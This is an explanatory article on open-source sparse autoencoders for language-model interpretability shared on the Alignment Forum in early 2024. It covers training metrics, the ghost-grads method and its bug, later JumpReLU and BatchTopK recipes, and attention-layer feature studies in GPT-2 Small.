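# Open-source sparse autoencoders on the Alignment Forum, January to March 2024

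## What sparse autoencoders are and how they reached the Alignment Forum

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, such as a language model. It rebuilds each vector of activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, chosen from thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing a person can name, such as text in Arabic script. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. In the autumn of 2023, two groups, one of them at the AI company Anthropic, published evidence that it worked on small language models. That winter, researchers outside Anthropic trained their own SAEs, released the weights and posted results on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI alignment.

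### Inside a transformer layer

The language models discussed here are all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in, usually in two steps.

The first step is attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. The head computes a weight for every position up to and including the current one, then takes the weighted sum of their "value" vectors. That sum is the head's z vector, and a linear map turns the z vectors of all the heads into the layer's attention output. The second step is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which handles each position separately. It uses a linear map to produce a wider vector, applies a simple nonlinear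 function to each entry, and uses another linear map to return to the original width. The entries of the wider vector are the neurons. After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

Researchers can train an SAE to reconstruct any of a model's activation vectors, such as the MLP's neuron activations, the MLP's output, the attention output or the residual stream.

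### Why single neurons were hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less natural units to study than they seem. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described one neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

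The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, with some interference when two overlapping concepts appear together. If most concepts are absent from most text, this interference is rare, and the benefit of representing more concepts outweighs it. But individual neurons become harder to interpret because each one contributes to many directions.

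Anthropic's team tried to train a model without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a toy case. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. That result pushed the team towards leaving the language model as it is and untangling its activations afterwards.

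### The autoencoder

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The SAE has m features, with m usually several times larger than n, and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset b_dec from x, measures how far the result points along each of m directions (the rows of W_enc), and adds a bias for each feature. ReLU then sets every negative number to zero. The resulting vector f holds m feature activations, most of them zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's column of W_dec by that feature's activation, then adds up these columns and the offset b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂.

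Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, on average over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the feature activations, favors using few features, with small activations. Without it the problem would have no useful answer, because a set of directions that outnumbers the dimensions of the space can reconstruct any vector in infinitely many ways. The columns of W_dec must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

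The other paper of that autumn, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), tied the two matrices together, so that the same direction detects a feature and writes it back. Anthropic did not tie them, and there is a good argument for that choice. When features are not perpendicular, the best direction for detecting one has to lean away from its neighbours, while the direction for writing it back does not. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who soon repeated Anthropic's experiment, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's two directions, where identical directions would give 1.

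### How to tell whether one is any good

Four measurements recur in nearly all the work of this period.

L0 is the average number of features active per token. Lower values generally make explanations easier to read but make the reconstruction worse.

Cross-entropy loss is the language model's average error in predicting the next token, measured in nats. To judge an SAE, researchers replace the model's real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much this loss rises.

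Loss recovered puts that rise on a scale:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Here L_original is the untouched model's loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss after setting the activation to zero. If a model's loss is 3.00, and it rises to 4.00 when the MLP is zeroed but only to 3.21 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 79%. Bricken and colleagues reported the same percentage for their main autoencoder. Percentages on this scale run high because zeroing an activation is a drastic change. In Nanda's one-layer model, replacing the MLP's activations with their average recovered 25%, even though the average is a constant that carries no information about the text.

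A dead feature is one that never activates. Once a feature's ReLU outputs zero on every input, no gradient reaches the feature's weights, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead features to match data points that the SAE was reconstructing badly, a method called "resampling".

None of these numbers measures whether a feature is interpretable. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that did but found none, and they relied partly on inspecting features by hand.

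### From two papers to a shared toolkit

Cunningham and colleagues built on an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey and others, and worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models from the research group EleutherAI. To score features automatically, they had a language model write a description of each feature from sample texts, then use the description to predict where the feature would fire. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored clearly higher than the alternatives in early layers, but by layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, an older statistical method, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one early-layer dictionary (the usual word for an SAE's set of features) scored between −0.11 and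 0.57.

*Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October 2023, with a smaller language model and far more data. The team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The case studies made the strongest impression. In one, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which a particular feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This second test is important because SAE training doesn't use any information about what the model does with its activations afterwards, so a feature that merely reflected patterns in the text would not be expected to have the right effect on the output.

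Anthropic published visualizations of its features, but its language model was a custom one. Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* provided public training code and two trained SAEs for an open one-layer model. Training took about 12 hours on a single graphics card, so almost anyone in the field could use the method. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret. Of the first eight features Nanda looked at outside this group, six seemed interpretable.

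Nanda also noticed that three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron activations could not affect anything downstream, because the model's 2,048 neurons fed a 512-dimensional residual stream. An SAE trained on the MLP's output would be four times smaller without losing anything that affects the rest of the model. On 5 December 2023, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released dictionaries trained on MLP outputs for all six layers of Pythia-70M, in *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*.

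| | Language model | Attached to | Features | Training tokens | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | custom, 1 layer | MLP neurons | 4,096 (main run) | 8 billion | 79% |
| Nanda | gelu-1l, 1 layer | MLP neurons | 16,384 | 2 billion | 92% |
| Marks and Mueller, first set | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | MLP output | 8,192 per layer | 800 million | 87–98% |
| Marks and Mueller, second set | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | MLP output | 32,768 per layer | 800 million | 72–95% |

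The two Pythia sets show the limits of the last column as a measure of quality. The second set had three times the L1 penalty, and most of its features died. On layer 3, it used about 40 features per token and recovered 77% of the loss, compared with 175 features and 90% for the first set. Yet Marks and Mueller tentatively thought the second set's features were more interpretable. They suspected that the first set scored well because of features that fired very often and meant little. Marks later deleted the 2,041 most frequent features from the first set's layer 3 dictionary, which brought it just below 40 features per token. Its loss recovered fell to 78%, still slightly better than the second set's 77%.

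More posts soon followed. A post on features in a model trained on children's stories appeared on 16 January 2024, and on 2 February Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. A post on 22 February was about whether SAEs find "true features". Meanwhile, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Nanda applied SAEs to attention layers in a series of posts that Conmy (2024) later collected in *Attention Output SAEs*.

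### GPT-2 Small and the MATS programme

Much of this work used GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI had released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. It runs on modest hardware but, unlike a one-layer model, has later layers that can build on earlier ones. Researchers also already understood parts of it well. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced the attention heads it uses for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "Alice and Bob went shopping, and Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". This gave SAE users a known answer to check their features against. An SAE is useful only for the model and layer whose activations it was trained on, so sharing weights is more useful when everyone studies the same model.

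Several of the people involved met through MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs new researchers with mentors. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe Nanda's part of the programme in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Nanda took 30 scholars into a remote training phase from 20 November to 22 December 2023. They watched Nanda do research live, attended lectures on SAEs and other techniques, and met in groups to read *Towards Monosemanticity* and the paper on indirect object identification. Then they worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chose 10 of them, mainly based on their sprint work, for the research phase in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024, where the chosen pairs continued their sprint projects.

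That timetable helps explain the burst of posts in the first quarter of 2024. Bloom was in this cohort, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* profile page. Kissane and Krzyzanowski are also MATS alumni, and they and their colleagues list Conmy and Nanda as collaborators on the paper that grew out of the attention posts. Across the whole programme that winter, interpretability featured in 52% of the scholars' final presentations, and the organisers decided to reduce its share in future cohorts.

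### Anthropic's monthly notes

Anthropic's interpretability team was publishing short "circuits updates" on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each one collects preliminary results, negative results and practical tips that might never appear in a paper. The team asks readers to treat them like the remarks of "a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting, a request repeated in *Circuits Updates* (2025). The notes were still valuable to people training SAEs elsewhere because they contained working details such as "ghost grads", a new way to revive dead features. Work outside Anthropic also influenced the team. In February 2024 Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan published a note on the site about Nanda's puzzle over the rarest features.

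The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported applying dictionary learning, the general name for this kind of decomposition, to the MLPs of an 8-layer transformer. Features in the last layer resembled those of the one-layer model, often firing on single tokens and predicting a plausible next one. Earlier layers held more abstract features. The most high-level ones appeared to be in layers 4 to 6 and included features for causes of death, interpersonal conflict and body language that conveys emotion. The team had looked for features relevant to safety, so these examples are far from a random sample, and it was less confident in their labels than in those of the October paper.

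Anthropic had also applied SAEs to much larger models, with billions of parameters. Many of the features were multilingual, firing on the same concept in different languages; one responded to the idea of uniqueness. These features were the best evidence so far that SAEs could pick out meaning as well as spelling, and that the method would work on large models. Outsiders could not check this evidence, because Anthropic did not report L0 or loss recovered for these SAEs.

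In the same issue, the team said it was unsure whether features are real parts of a model or just a useful way to describe it. It had earlier tried dictionary learning on tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, and had found readable features, mostly templates for different ways of drawing each digit. But the reconstruction error never levelled off as the team added features, which it might have done if the networks contained a fixed set. The team reported the same pattern in its language-model work.

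## Training runs: the GPT-2 Small residual-stream autoencoders and Anthropic's advice

The January issue of Anthropic's notes also described the ghost grads method in detail. Joseph Bloom, who was then training SAEs on GPT-2 Small, adopted it within about a week. On 2 February Bloom released 12 SAEs with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). The weights are still in use, but the post's explanation of why training had gone so well turned out to be partly wrong.

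### Twelve autoencoders

Bloom trained one SAE on the input to each of the model's 12 layers. The layer 0 SAE therefore works on the token and position embeddings, which start the residual stream, and the layer 11 SAE works on the stream just before the last layer.

Each SAE has 24,576 features, 32 for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. All 12 trained on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens, with an L1 coefficient (the λ in the training loss) of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The code stored about 500,000 activations at a time and shuffled them so that each training batch would mix activations from different passages. It refilled and reshuffled the store whenever training had used half of it.

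| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Live features | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.2 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.7 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.1 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.2 | 100% | 3.57 |
| GPT-2 Small alone | | | | 3.3 |

Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. The last column gives the language model's loss with only one SAE in place at a time.

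Loss is logarithmic, so the rise from 3.3 to 3.57 is a 31% increase in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser as uncertain as the model. It is about 27.1 (e^3.3) for GPT-2 Small and about 35.5 (e^3.57) with the layer 11 SAE. Bloom called the reconstruction pretty good, and readers soon challenged that.

The layer 11 SAE would have looked much better if measured by loss recovered. Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, warns that this score overstates quality on the residual stream because it uses zeroed activations as its baseline, and zeroing erases everything the earlier layers have computed. If this left the model guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, its loss would be 10.8 and the SAE would score 96%.

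L0 climbs from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, which might mean that later layers represent more things at once. Georg Lang suggested to Bloom that L0 might instead rise because activation vectors get longer in later layers. When they double in length, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so a fixed L1 coefficient creates less pressure for sparsity. This may not be right. A reader quoted a line of Bloom's code that divides the squared error by the length of the (centred) activation vector, which would make both terms grow at the same rate. Weaker pressure for sparsity should also have improved reconstruction in later layers, but variance explained is mostly lower there.

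### Why training became cheaper

A week before the release, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens. An SAE with half as many features, trained on 300 million tokens, took 3 hours and had similar variance explained, L0 and loss recovered. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features times training steps, as Anthropic noted that April. Features times tokens fell by a factor of 6.7 between Bloom's two runs, and so did the training time, so the whole speedup came from using fewer features and less text.

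Dead features had made the earlier runs long. Bloom had been reviving them by resampling three times per run, and each time the loss jumped and training had to continue until the loss settled again. The SAE also had to be larger to make up for the many features that would end up dead.

Weakening the L1 penalty keeps more features alive, but it encourages dense features, which fire on more than one token in 100 or even one in 10. Dense features greatly improve reconstruction but are generally uninterpretable. Bloom plotted a histogram of how often each feature fired to check for both dead and dense features. In a good run, most features fired on between one token in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

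Anthropic's February issue proposed an explanation of how features die, based on the rare, nearly identical features that had puzzled Nanda. In this account, the L1 penalty pushes down any feature that fires before it has learned a useful output direction. The feature's encoder weights shrink towards zero on most neurons but remain on the few that are weakly active on all text. Because the encoder first subtracts a constant offset, those neurons give it a nearly constant input, and the weights on them act as an extra negative bias. Features that fail this way all end up with the same encoder direction.

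Bloom credited the improvement to ghost grads and two simpler changes. One was learning-rate warmup, which starts training with very small steps and gradually enlarges them. Arthur Conmy had found that warmup saved features that otherwise died early. Bloom's code treated a feature as dead only after 5,000 steps without firing, so ghost grads could not help before then.

The other change was to initialize the decoder bias to the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Anthropic had recommended this from the start, and it seemed to prevent the dense features that had given earlier runs deceptively good statistics. Bloom found that in some trained SAEs the final bias was closer to the geometric median of about 250,000 sampled activations than to their mean. But Bloom thought that initializing to the mean might work just as well, and had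 not tested the changes one at a time.

### How ghost grads work

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton described the method in Anthropic's January issue. It adds a term to the training loss, computed as follows:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the error vector x − x̂, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead features, meaning those that have not fired for 2 million tokens, and with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
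3. Rescale this "ghost" output to half the length of the error vector.
4. Compute the squared error between the error vector and the rescaled ghost output.
5. Multiply the result by whatever factor makes it equal to the ordinary reconstruction error.
6. Add it to the total loss.

Training treats the scaling factors in steps 3 and 5 as constants, so no gradient flows through them.

The exponential lets through the gradient that ReLU blocks. A dead feature's pre-activation (the encoder's output before the ReLU) is negative on every input, but the exponential is still positive and rising for negative inputs. At −2, its value and slope are both about 0.14. A dead feature can add more to the ghost output only if its pre-activation rises. Since the ghost output is only half as long as its target, the error vector, the gradient tends to raise the pre-activation. The gradient also turns the feature's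 decoder direction towards whatever the live features are missing.

Anthropic found that ghost grads left very few dead features, often none. The resulting SAEs performed at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling that had the same number of live features. The second pass roughly doubled the computation, but in very large SAEs more than half the features could die even with resampling, so a smaller SAE with ghost grads often needed less computation overall.

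### What became of ghost grads

Within a day of the release, someone pointed out that Bloom's code mistakenly applied the exponential after ReLU. For a dead feature, ReLU gives 0 whatever the input, and the exponential of 0 is always 1, so the slope is zero. The ghost term was mainly meant to supply a gradient to the encoder weights, but it gave them none and could train only the decoder directions.

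After further experiments, Bloom corrected the explanation. The later layers had few dead features largely because the new SAEs were smaller, and smaller SAEs have fewer dead features. Bloom had cut the number of features after concluding that ghost grads worked, which hid the bug. A correct implementation did reduce dead features further, but the "100%" entries in the table are not evidence for ghost grads.

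Anthropic's code also had a bug, which marked every feature as dead for an initial period of training, so ghost grads applied to all of them. When the team removed the bug, training loss got worse. The February issue also reported that ghost grads were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

In April, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) offered an explanation for much of this. Senthooran Rajamanoharan had tested ghost grads on models ranging from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters. Ghost grads kept features alive and worked better than doing nothing about dead features, but they typically recovered less of the loss than resampling did at the same L0. The cause seemed to be step 5, or more generally that the ghost term is the same size however many dead features share it, so a single dead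 feature in a wide SAE would get an update orders of magnitude larger than if many features were dead. Multiplying the term by the fraction of features that are dead (by 0.1 if 10% are dead) made ghost grads about as good as resampling.

That fix also explained why Anthropic's bug had helped. Treating every feature as dead weakens the push on each one, and once the term was rescaled, doing so no longer helped. Google DeepMind also found that training could become unstable when a supposedly dead feature fired strongly, because the exponential became huge. It prevented this by replacing positive pre-activations with zero before taking the exponential, whereas Bloom's bug had replaced the negative ones. Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default.

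Anthropic reported in its March update that bug fixes and other changes had lowered its training losses, and that several earlier tricks no longer helped meaningfully. It also added notes to its January and February updates saying that its views on ghost grads, pruning and the optimizer setting beta1 had changed. Its April update gave the new recipe, in which fewer than 1% of features died, so Anthropic no longer used resampling or ghost grads, which it had introduced about three months earlier.

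### Better scores, worse features

The February issue also contained an experiment that is more worrying for anyone who judges SAEs by their metrics. The L1 penalty makes features fire more weakly than accurate reconstruction requires, a problem called shrinkage. Anthropic tried replacing it with this penalty on each activation f:

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

The penalty has slope A near zero, so it affects weak activations like an L1 penalty with coefficient A. It flattens out for large activations, so it no longer shrinks them.

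With the tanh penalty, the SAEs achieved better combinations of L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to dense features, some of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A and B over a wide range did not help. L1 may need to penalize strong activations to work, but Anthropic rejected the simplest version of that idea because it implied that a strong enough tanh penalty would remove the dense features. The team dropped the approach.

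### What replaced these recipes

Anthropic's April recipe kept ReLU and a form of L1. Its most important change was to drop the rule that decoder columns have length 1. Instead, the penalty multiplied each feature's activation by the length of its column. The penalty's coefficient started at zero and rose over the first 5% of training. The team rescaled each set of activations to a standard average length so that the same coefficient would have the same effect across models.

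Since then many researchers have abandoned L1. SAELens is an open library that grew out of Bloom's code. Its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, calls standard L1 SAEs a "legacy architecture" and recommends two main alternatives. One is BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of tokens. This lets researchers choose the average L0 directly instead of searching for the penalty that produces it, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* points out. The other is JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, outputs zero below it and leaves larger values unchanged.

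In January 2025, Anthropic published a JumpReLU recipe that brought back the tanh penalty. The recipe also adds a small penalty on features that fail to fire, which gives them a gradient, as ghost grads did, but much more simply. Anthropic published no benchmarks for it, and few people outside the company seem to have tried it at first. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* (2025), a post from a later MATS cohort, found it far easier to use than Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU method, which needed about 2 billion tokens.

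McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also used JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They penalized departures from a target L0 and added a separate penalty on features that fire too often. Their run still began with a learning-rate warmup, which has lasted longest of the three changes that Bloom credited.

| | Activation function | Sparsity penalty | Decoder bias starts at |
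|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, February 2024 | ReLU | L1 | geometric median |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | ReLU | L1 times decoder length | zero |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | JumpReLU | tanh | zero |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | JumpReLU | distance from a target L0 | zero |

### Weights, dashboards and code

Bloom's training recipe is obsolete, but the release remains useful as infrastructure. Bloom put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, along with code that loaded an SAE with GPT-2 Small and suitable text. The release also included dashboards, pages showing the text on which a feature fires most strongly and the tokens it promotes. Callum McDougall had built the dashboard software as a copy of Anthropic's. One layer 2 feature fired on "President" and promoted presidents' first names, one in layer 5 fired on thanks and apologies, and one in layer 10 fired on violence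 and conflict.

Soon after the release, the developer of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, uploaded about the first 3,000 features from every layer, and later the rest. Visitors could look up a feature by number, propose an explanation and have a language model score it. This let people inspect an SAE without training one. As of 2026, the site still hosts the collection, and its page for Bloom's *6-RES-JB*, the layer 6 SAE, lists all 24,576 features.

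The code became SAELens, now in its sixth major version and credited to Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. It trains SAEs and loads those of other groups, including Google DeepMind's. Hugging Face's instructions for loading Google's *Gemma Scope 2* weights use SAELens, with "gpt2-small-res-jb", the release name of Bloom's SAEs from February 2024, as the example.

### What training metrics can show

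Training metrics are good for identifying failed runs but much less reliable for comparing successful ones. A high share of dead features means wasted capacity, and a large rise in the language model's loss means the reconstruction is missing something the model uses. But Anthropic found cases where training for twice as long with half the features changed the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1% while cutting L0 by 30%. There is also no standard for how long a feature must be inactive to count as dead. Bloom used a cutoff of 5,000 training steps, while Anthropic used 2 million tokens in January and 10 million in April.

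Later tests found a similar gap between reconstruction and other measures of quality. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* compared five newer kinds of SAE, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, designed mainly to improve reconstruction. Their results were often hard to distinguish on a broader set of measures, including automated scoring of how interpretable the features are.

No such benchmark existed in February 2024. Bloom's evidence that the features were interpretable was a handful of dashboards, which the post called anecdotal. Bloom also warned that the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be very misleading about what it does on other inputs.

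## Studies of single features and heads in attention layers

Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski, who did most of the work behind the attention-layer posts, studied a few features much more closely than Bloom had. They traced these features back to the attention heads and earlier words that produced them, and forward to their effect on the model's next-token prediction. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., June 2024), which grew out of the posts, describes the method formally.

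### Tracing a feature to heads and source tokens

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, which makes them hard to tell apart. Kissane and colleagues trained each SAE one step earlier, on the concatenated z vectors of all the heads in a layer, where each head's values are still separate. In GPT-2 Small, each of the 12 heads supplies 64 numbers, for a total of 768. Only a linear map separates the concatenated vector from the layer's output, so they expected to find the same features in either place. They trained one SAE per layer rather than one per head so that it could learn features that several heads produce together.

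Each feature's encoder direction w then divides into blocks, one per head. Before the ReLU, the feature's activation is

p = b + w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + w_H·z_H

Here z_h is the z vector of head h, w_h is the matching block of w, and b collects the constant terms. The product w_h·z_h is what head h contributes. But z_h is itself a weighted sum of value vectors:

z_h = Σ_s A_h(s) v_h(s)

A_h(s) is the attention weight that head h gives to source token s, and v_h(s) is that token's value vector. Source token s therefore contributes A_h(s) (w_h·v_h(s)) through head h. The authors call this way of splitting an activation direct feature attribution (DFA).

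In an invented example, b is −0.5 and three heads contribute 4.2, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 4.0. Nearly all of this comes from the first head. If that head gives a weight of 0.8 to an earlier "board", where w_h·v_h is 5.0, then "board" contributes 4.0 of the head's 4.2. The other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.2 and, if w_h·v_h averages 1.0 over them, contribute the other 0.2.

A commenter objected that ReLU is not linear, but the split still holds whenever the feature is active, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. A more serious limit is that DFA takes the attention weights as given, so in the example it shows that the head copied information from "board", but not why the head attended to "board".

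The authors also used decoder-weight attribution, a measure that takes less compute and needs no text. A feature's decoder direction also divides into blocks, one per head, and a head's score is the length of its block divided by the sum of all the blocks' lengths. This is only a proxy for what the head does on real text. It usually ranked features much as DFA did, but the two measures agreed poorly for a few heads, and the authors recommended DFA to anyone repeating their work.

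### The "board" feature

The first post came from a two-week research sprint and was about the second attention layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model. The SAE had 16,384 features and trained overnight on a single graphics card. It recovered 87% of the loss with an L0 of about 12, and 24% of its features were dead. Of the first 50 features, 38 were alive, and the authors judged 82% of those interpretable.

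One of these features seemed to mean "'board' is next by induction". Induction is predicting B after A because "A B" appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a passage contains "blackboard" and later "black", the feature fires on the second "black".

To test this reading, the authors wrote a simple rule that flags "board" induction and compared it with the feature on 1 million tokens. Strong activations matched the rule well, but weak ones often did not. The overall correlation was only 0.50, although a yes-or-no rule cannot perfectly match a graded activation. Some mismatches were looser forms of induction that the rule missed. The SAE may also have been too small. Its 16,384 features cannot include an induction feature for each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, so existing features may activate weakly in place of missing ones. The rule also flagged 68 places where the feature did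 not activate. The authors checked them all by hand and found that "board" was clearly not a sensible prediction, often because the text gave stronger reasons to repeat another word.

They then tested two rival explanations. If the feature detected induction in general, it would fire throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it fired only where "board" came next. If it fired whenever the model predicted "board", it would fire after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it did so only when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

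The feature also had the expected effect on the output. It raised the score of "board" more than that of any other token. When the authors ablated it, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from tokens where "board" was the correct next word.

DFA attributed 94% of the variance in the feature's activation to head 1.6 (head 6 of layer 1, counting both from zero). Its attention pattern on repeated random text confirmed that it is an induction head. Most of its contribution came from earlier "board" tokens, and their share exceeded 99.9% for activations above 5. The feature also depended on head 0.2, which attends to the previous token. This fits the usual account of induction, in which an early head marks "board" as the token that followed "black", and a later head uses that mark to find it.

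This is strong evidence about one feature, because the tests cover its inputs, its effects and the route between them. But a single feature provides little evidence of how many others would pass the same tests, especially since this one interested the authors because induction features seemed to be unique to attention layers.

### Hundreds of induction features

Krzyzanowski searched for more features of this kind among the 586 with a decoder-weight attribution of at least 60% to head 1.6. The behavioural test for each feature used the token it promoted most. A feature passed if, in more than 60% of cases, it was inactive before that token's first appearance in a text and active just before its later ones. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 control features that had little attribution to head 1.6.

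The contrast makes it very unlikely that "board" was a fluke. The test is incomplete, since it does not check that the head copied its information from earlier instances of the promoted token. Worryingly, if a model has several families with one feature per token, an SAE that captures them all will have to be enormous.

Head 1.6 contributed to code completion as well as induction. When the authors replaced its output with its average, loss also rose on code. For instance, on tokens where a feature for underscores in code fired, loss rose from 0.53 to 0.84. Doing the same to another head raised it only to 0.56.

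Conversely, a feature for "in a question starting with 'Which'" drew on several heads, and the top three all mainly copied information from "Which" tokens. But where "Which" appeared twice, one head favoured the latest instance and another split its attention about equally. The authors wondered whether this was attention-head superposition, the hypothesis that models spread one attention task across several heads, much as they spread concepts across neurons, but did not think their example settled the matter. In January 2024 Anthropic had produced something similar in a toy model by training two heads to do the work of five, though signs of superposition mostly disappeared unless each of the five moved only a little information.

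### All twelve layers of GPT-2 Small

For the second post, Kissane trained an SAE on every attention layer of GPT-2 Small. The June paper gives the results, including how many of 30 randomly chosen live features in each layer two of the authors judged interpretable. These are some of the layers:

| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
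| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

Loss recovered exceeded 80% in ten of the twelve layers, and raters judged an average of 80% of features interpretable. They used fairly strict criteria, such as a clear pattern in all 20 of a feature's strongest examples. But they were rating their own SAEs, and they rated 30 features per layer, so the intervals are too wide to rank most layers with confidence.

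The post also described kinds of feature that the authors had not noticed in the two-layer model:

- Successor features continue a sequence, for example by predicting 17 after 15 and 16.
- Name mover features predict a name that appeared earlier in the text.
- Suppression features make the model less likely to repeat an earlier word, such as "paper".
- N-gram features complete stock phrases, such as "and a half" after a number.

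Decoder-weight attribution linked the first three kinds to heads that other researchers had already identified as performing these functions. That agreement is reassuring, but it also reflects what the authors were looking for. They acknowledged that familiar families were easier to spot and probably overrepresented. The n-gram feature was more surprising, because recognizing "a" after a number and the word "and" seems to require combining several conditions at one position, which they would have expected an MLP to do.

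### What each head does

The third post, published on 6 March 2024, studied heads rather than single features. For each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, Krzyzanowski read the 10 features with the highest decoder-weight attribution to that head and looked for a common theme. In early layers the themes were mostly single words, word pairs and other simple patterns. They became more abstract up to layer 9, where one head's features were about what was happening to time or to someone's eyes. After that, they shifted back towards grammar.

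In 14 heads, all 10 features seemed closely related. Every top feature of head 8.1, for example, involved copying a preposition from earlier in the text. The authors concluded that the other 130 heads, just over 90%, were polysemantic. They confirmed this for head 10.2, whose features suggested that it both copied digits and completed web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks.

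The paper treats 90% as a lower bound because a head whose top ten features are related may have other roles further down the list. This is a fair point about the 14 apparently monosemantic heads, but the method can also wrongly class a head as polysemantic if the reader fails to see what its features have in common. Head 5.10 was a borderline case. All its top features tracked the topic of the text, but Krzyzanowski classed it as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. Another 8 heads had only one or two features that did not fit. The ranking also favours features that rely mainly on one head, so it misses much of what heads do together.

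*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly cites the post as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads. Krzyzanowski described roles for many of these heads and concluded that they each had more than one.

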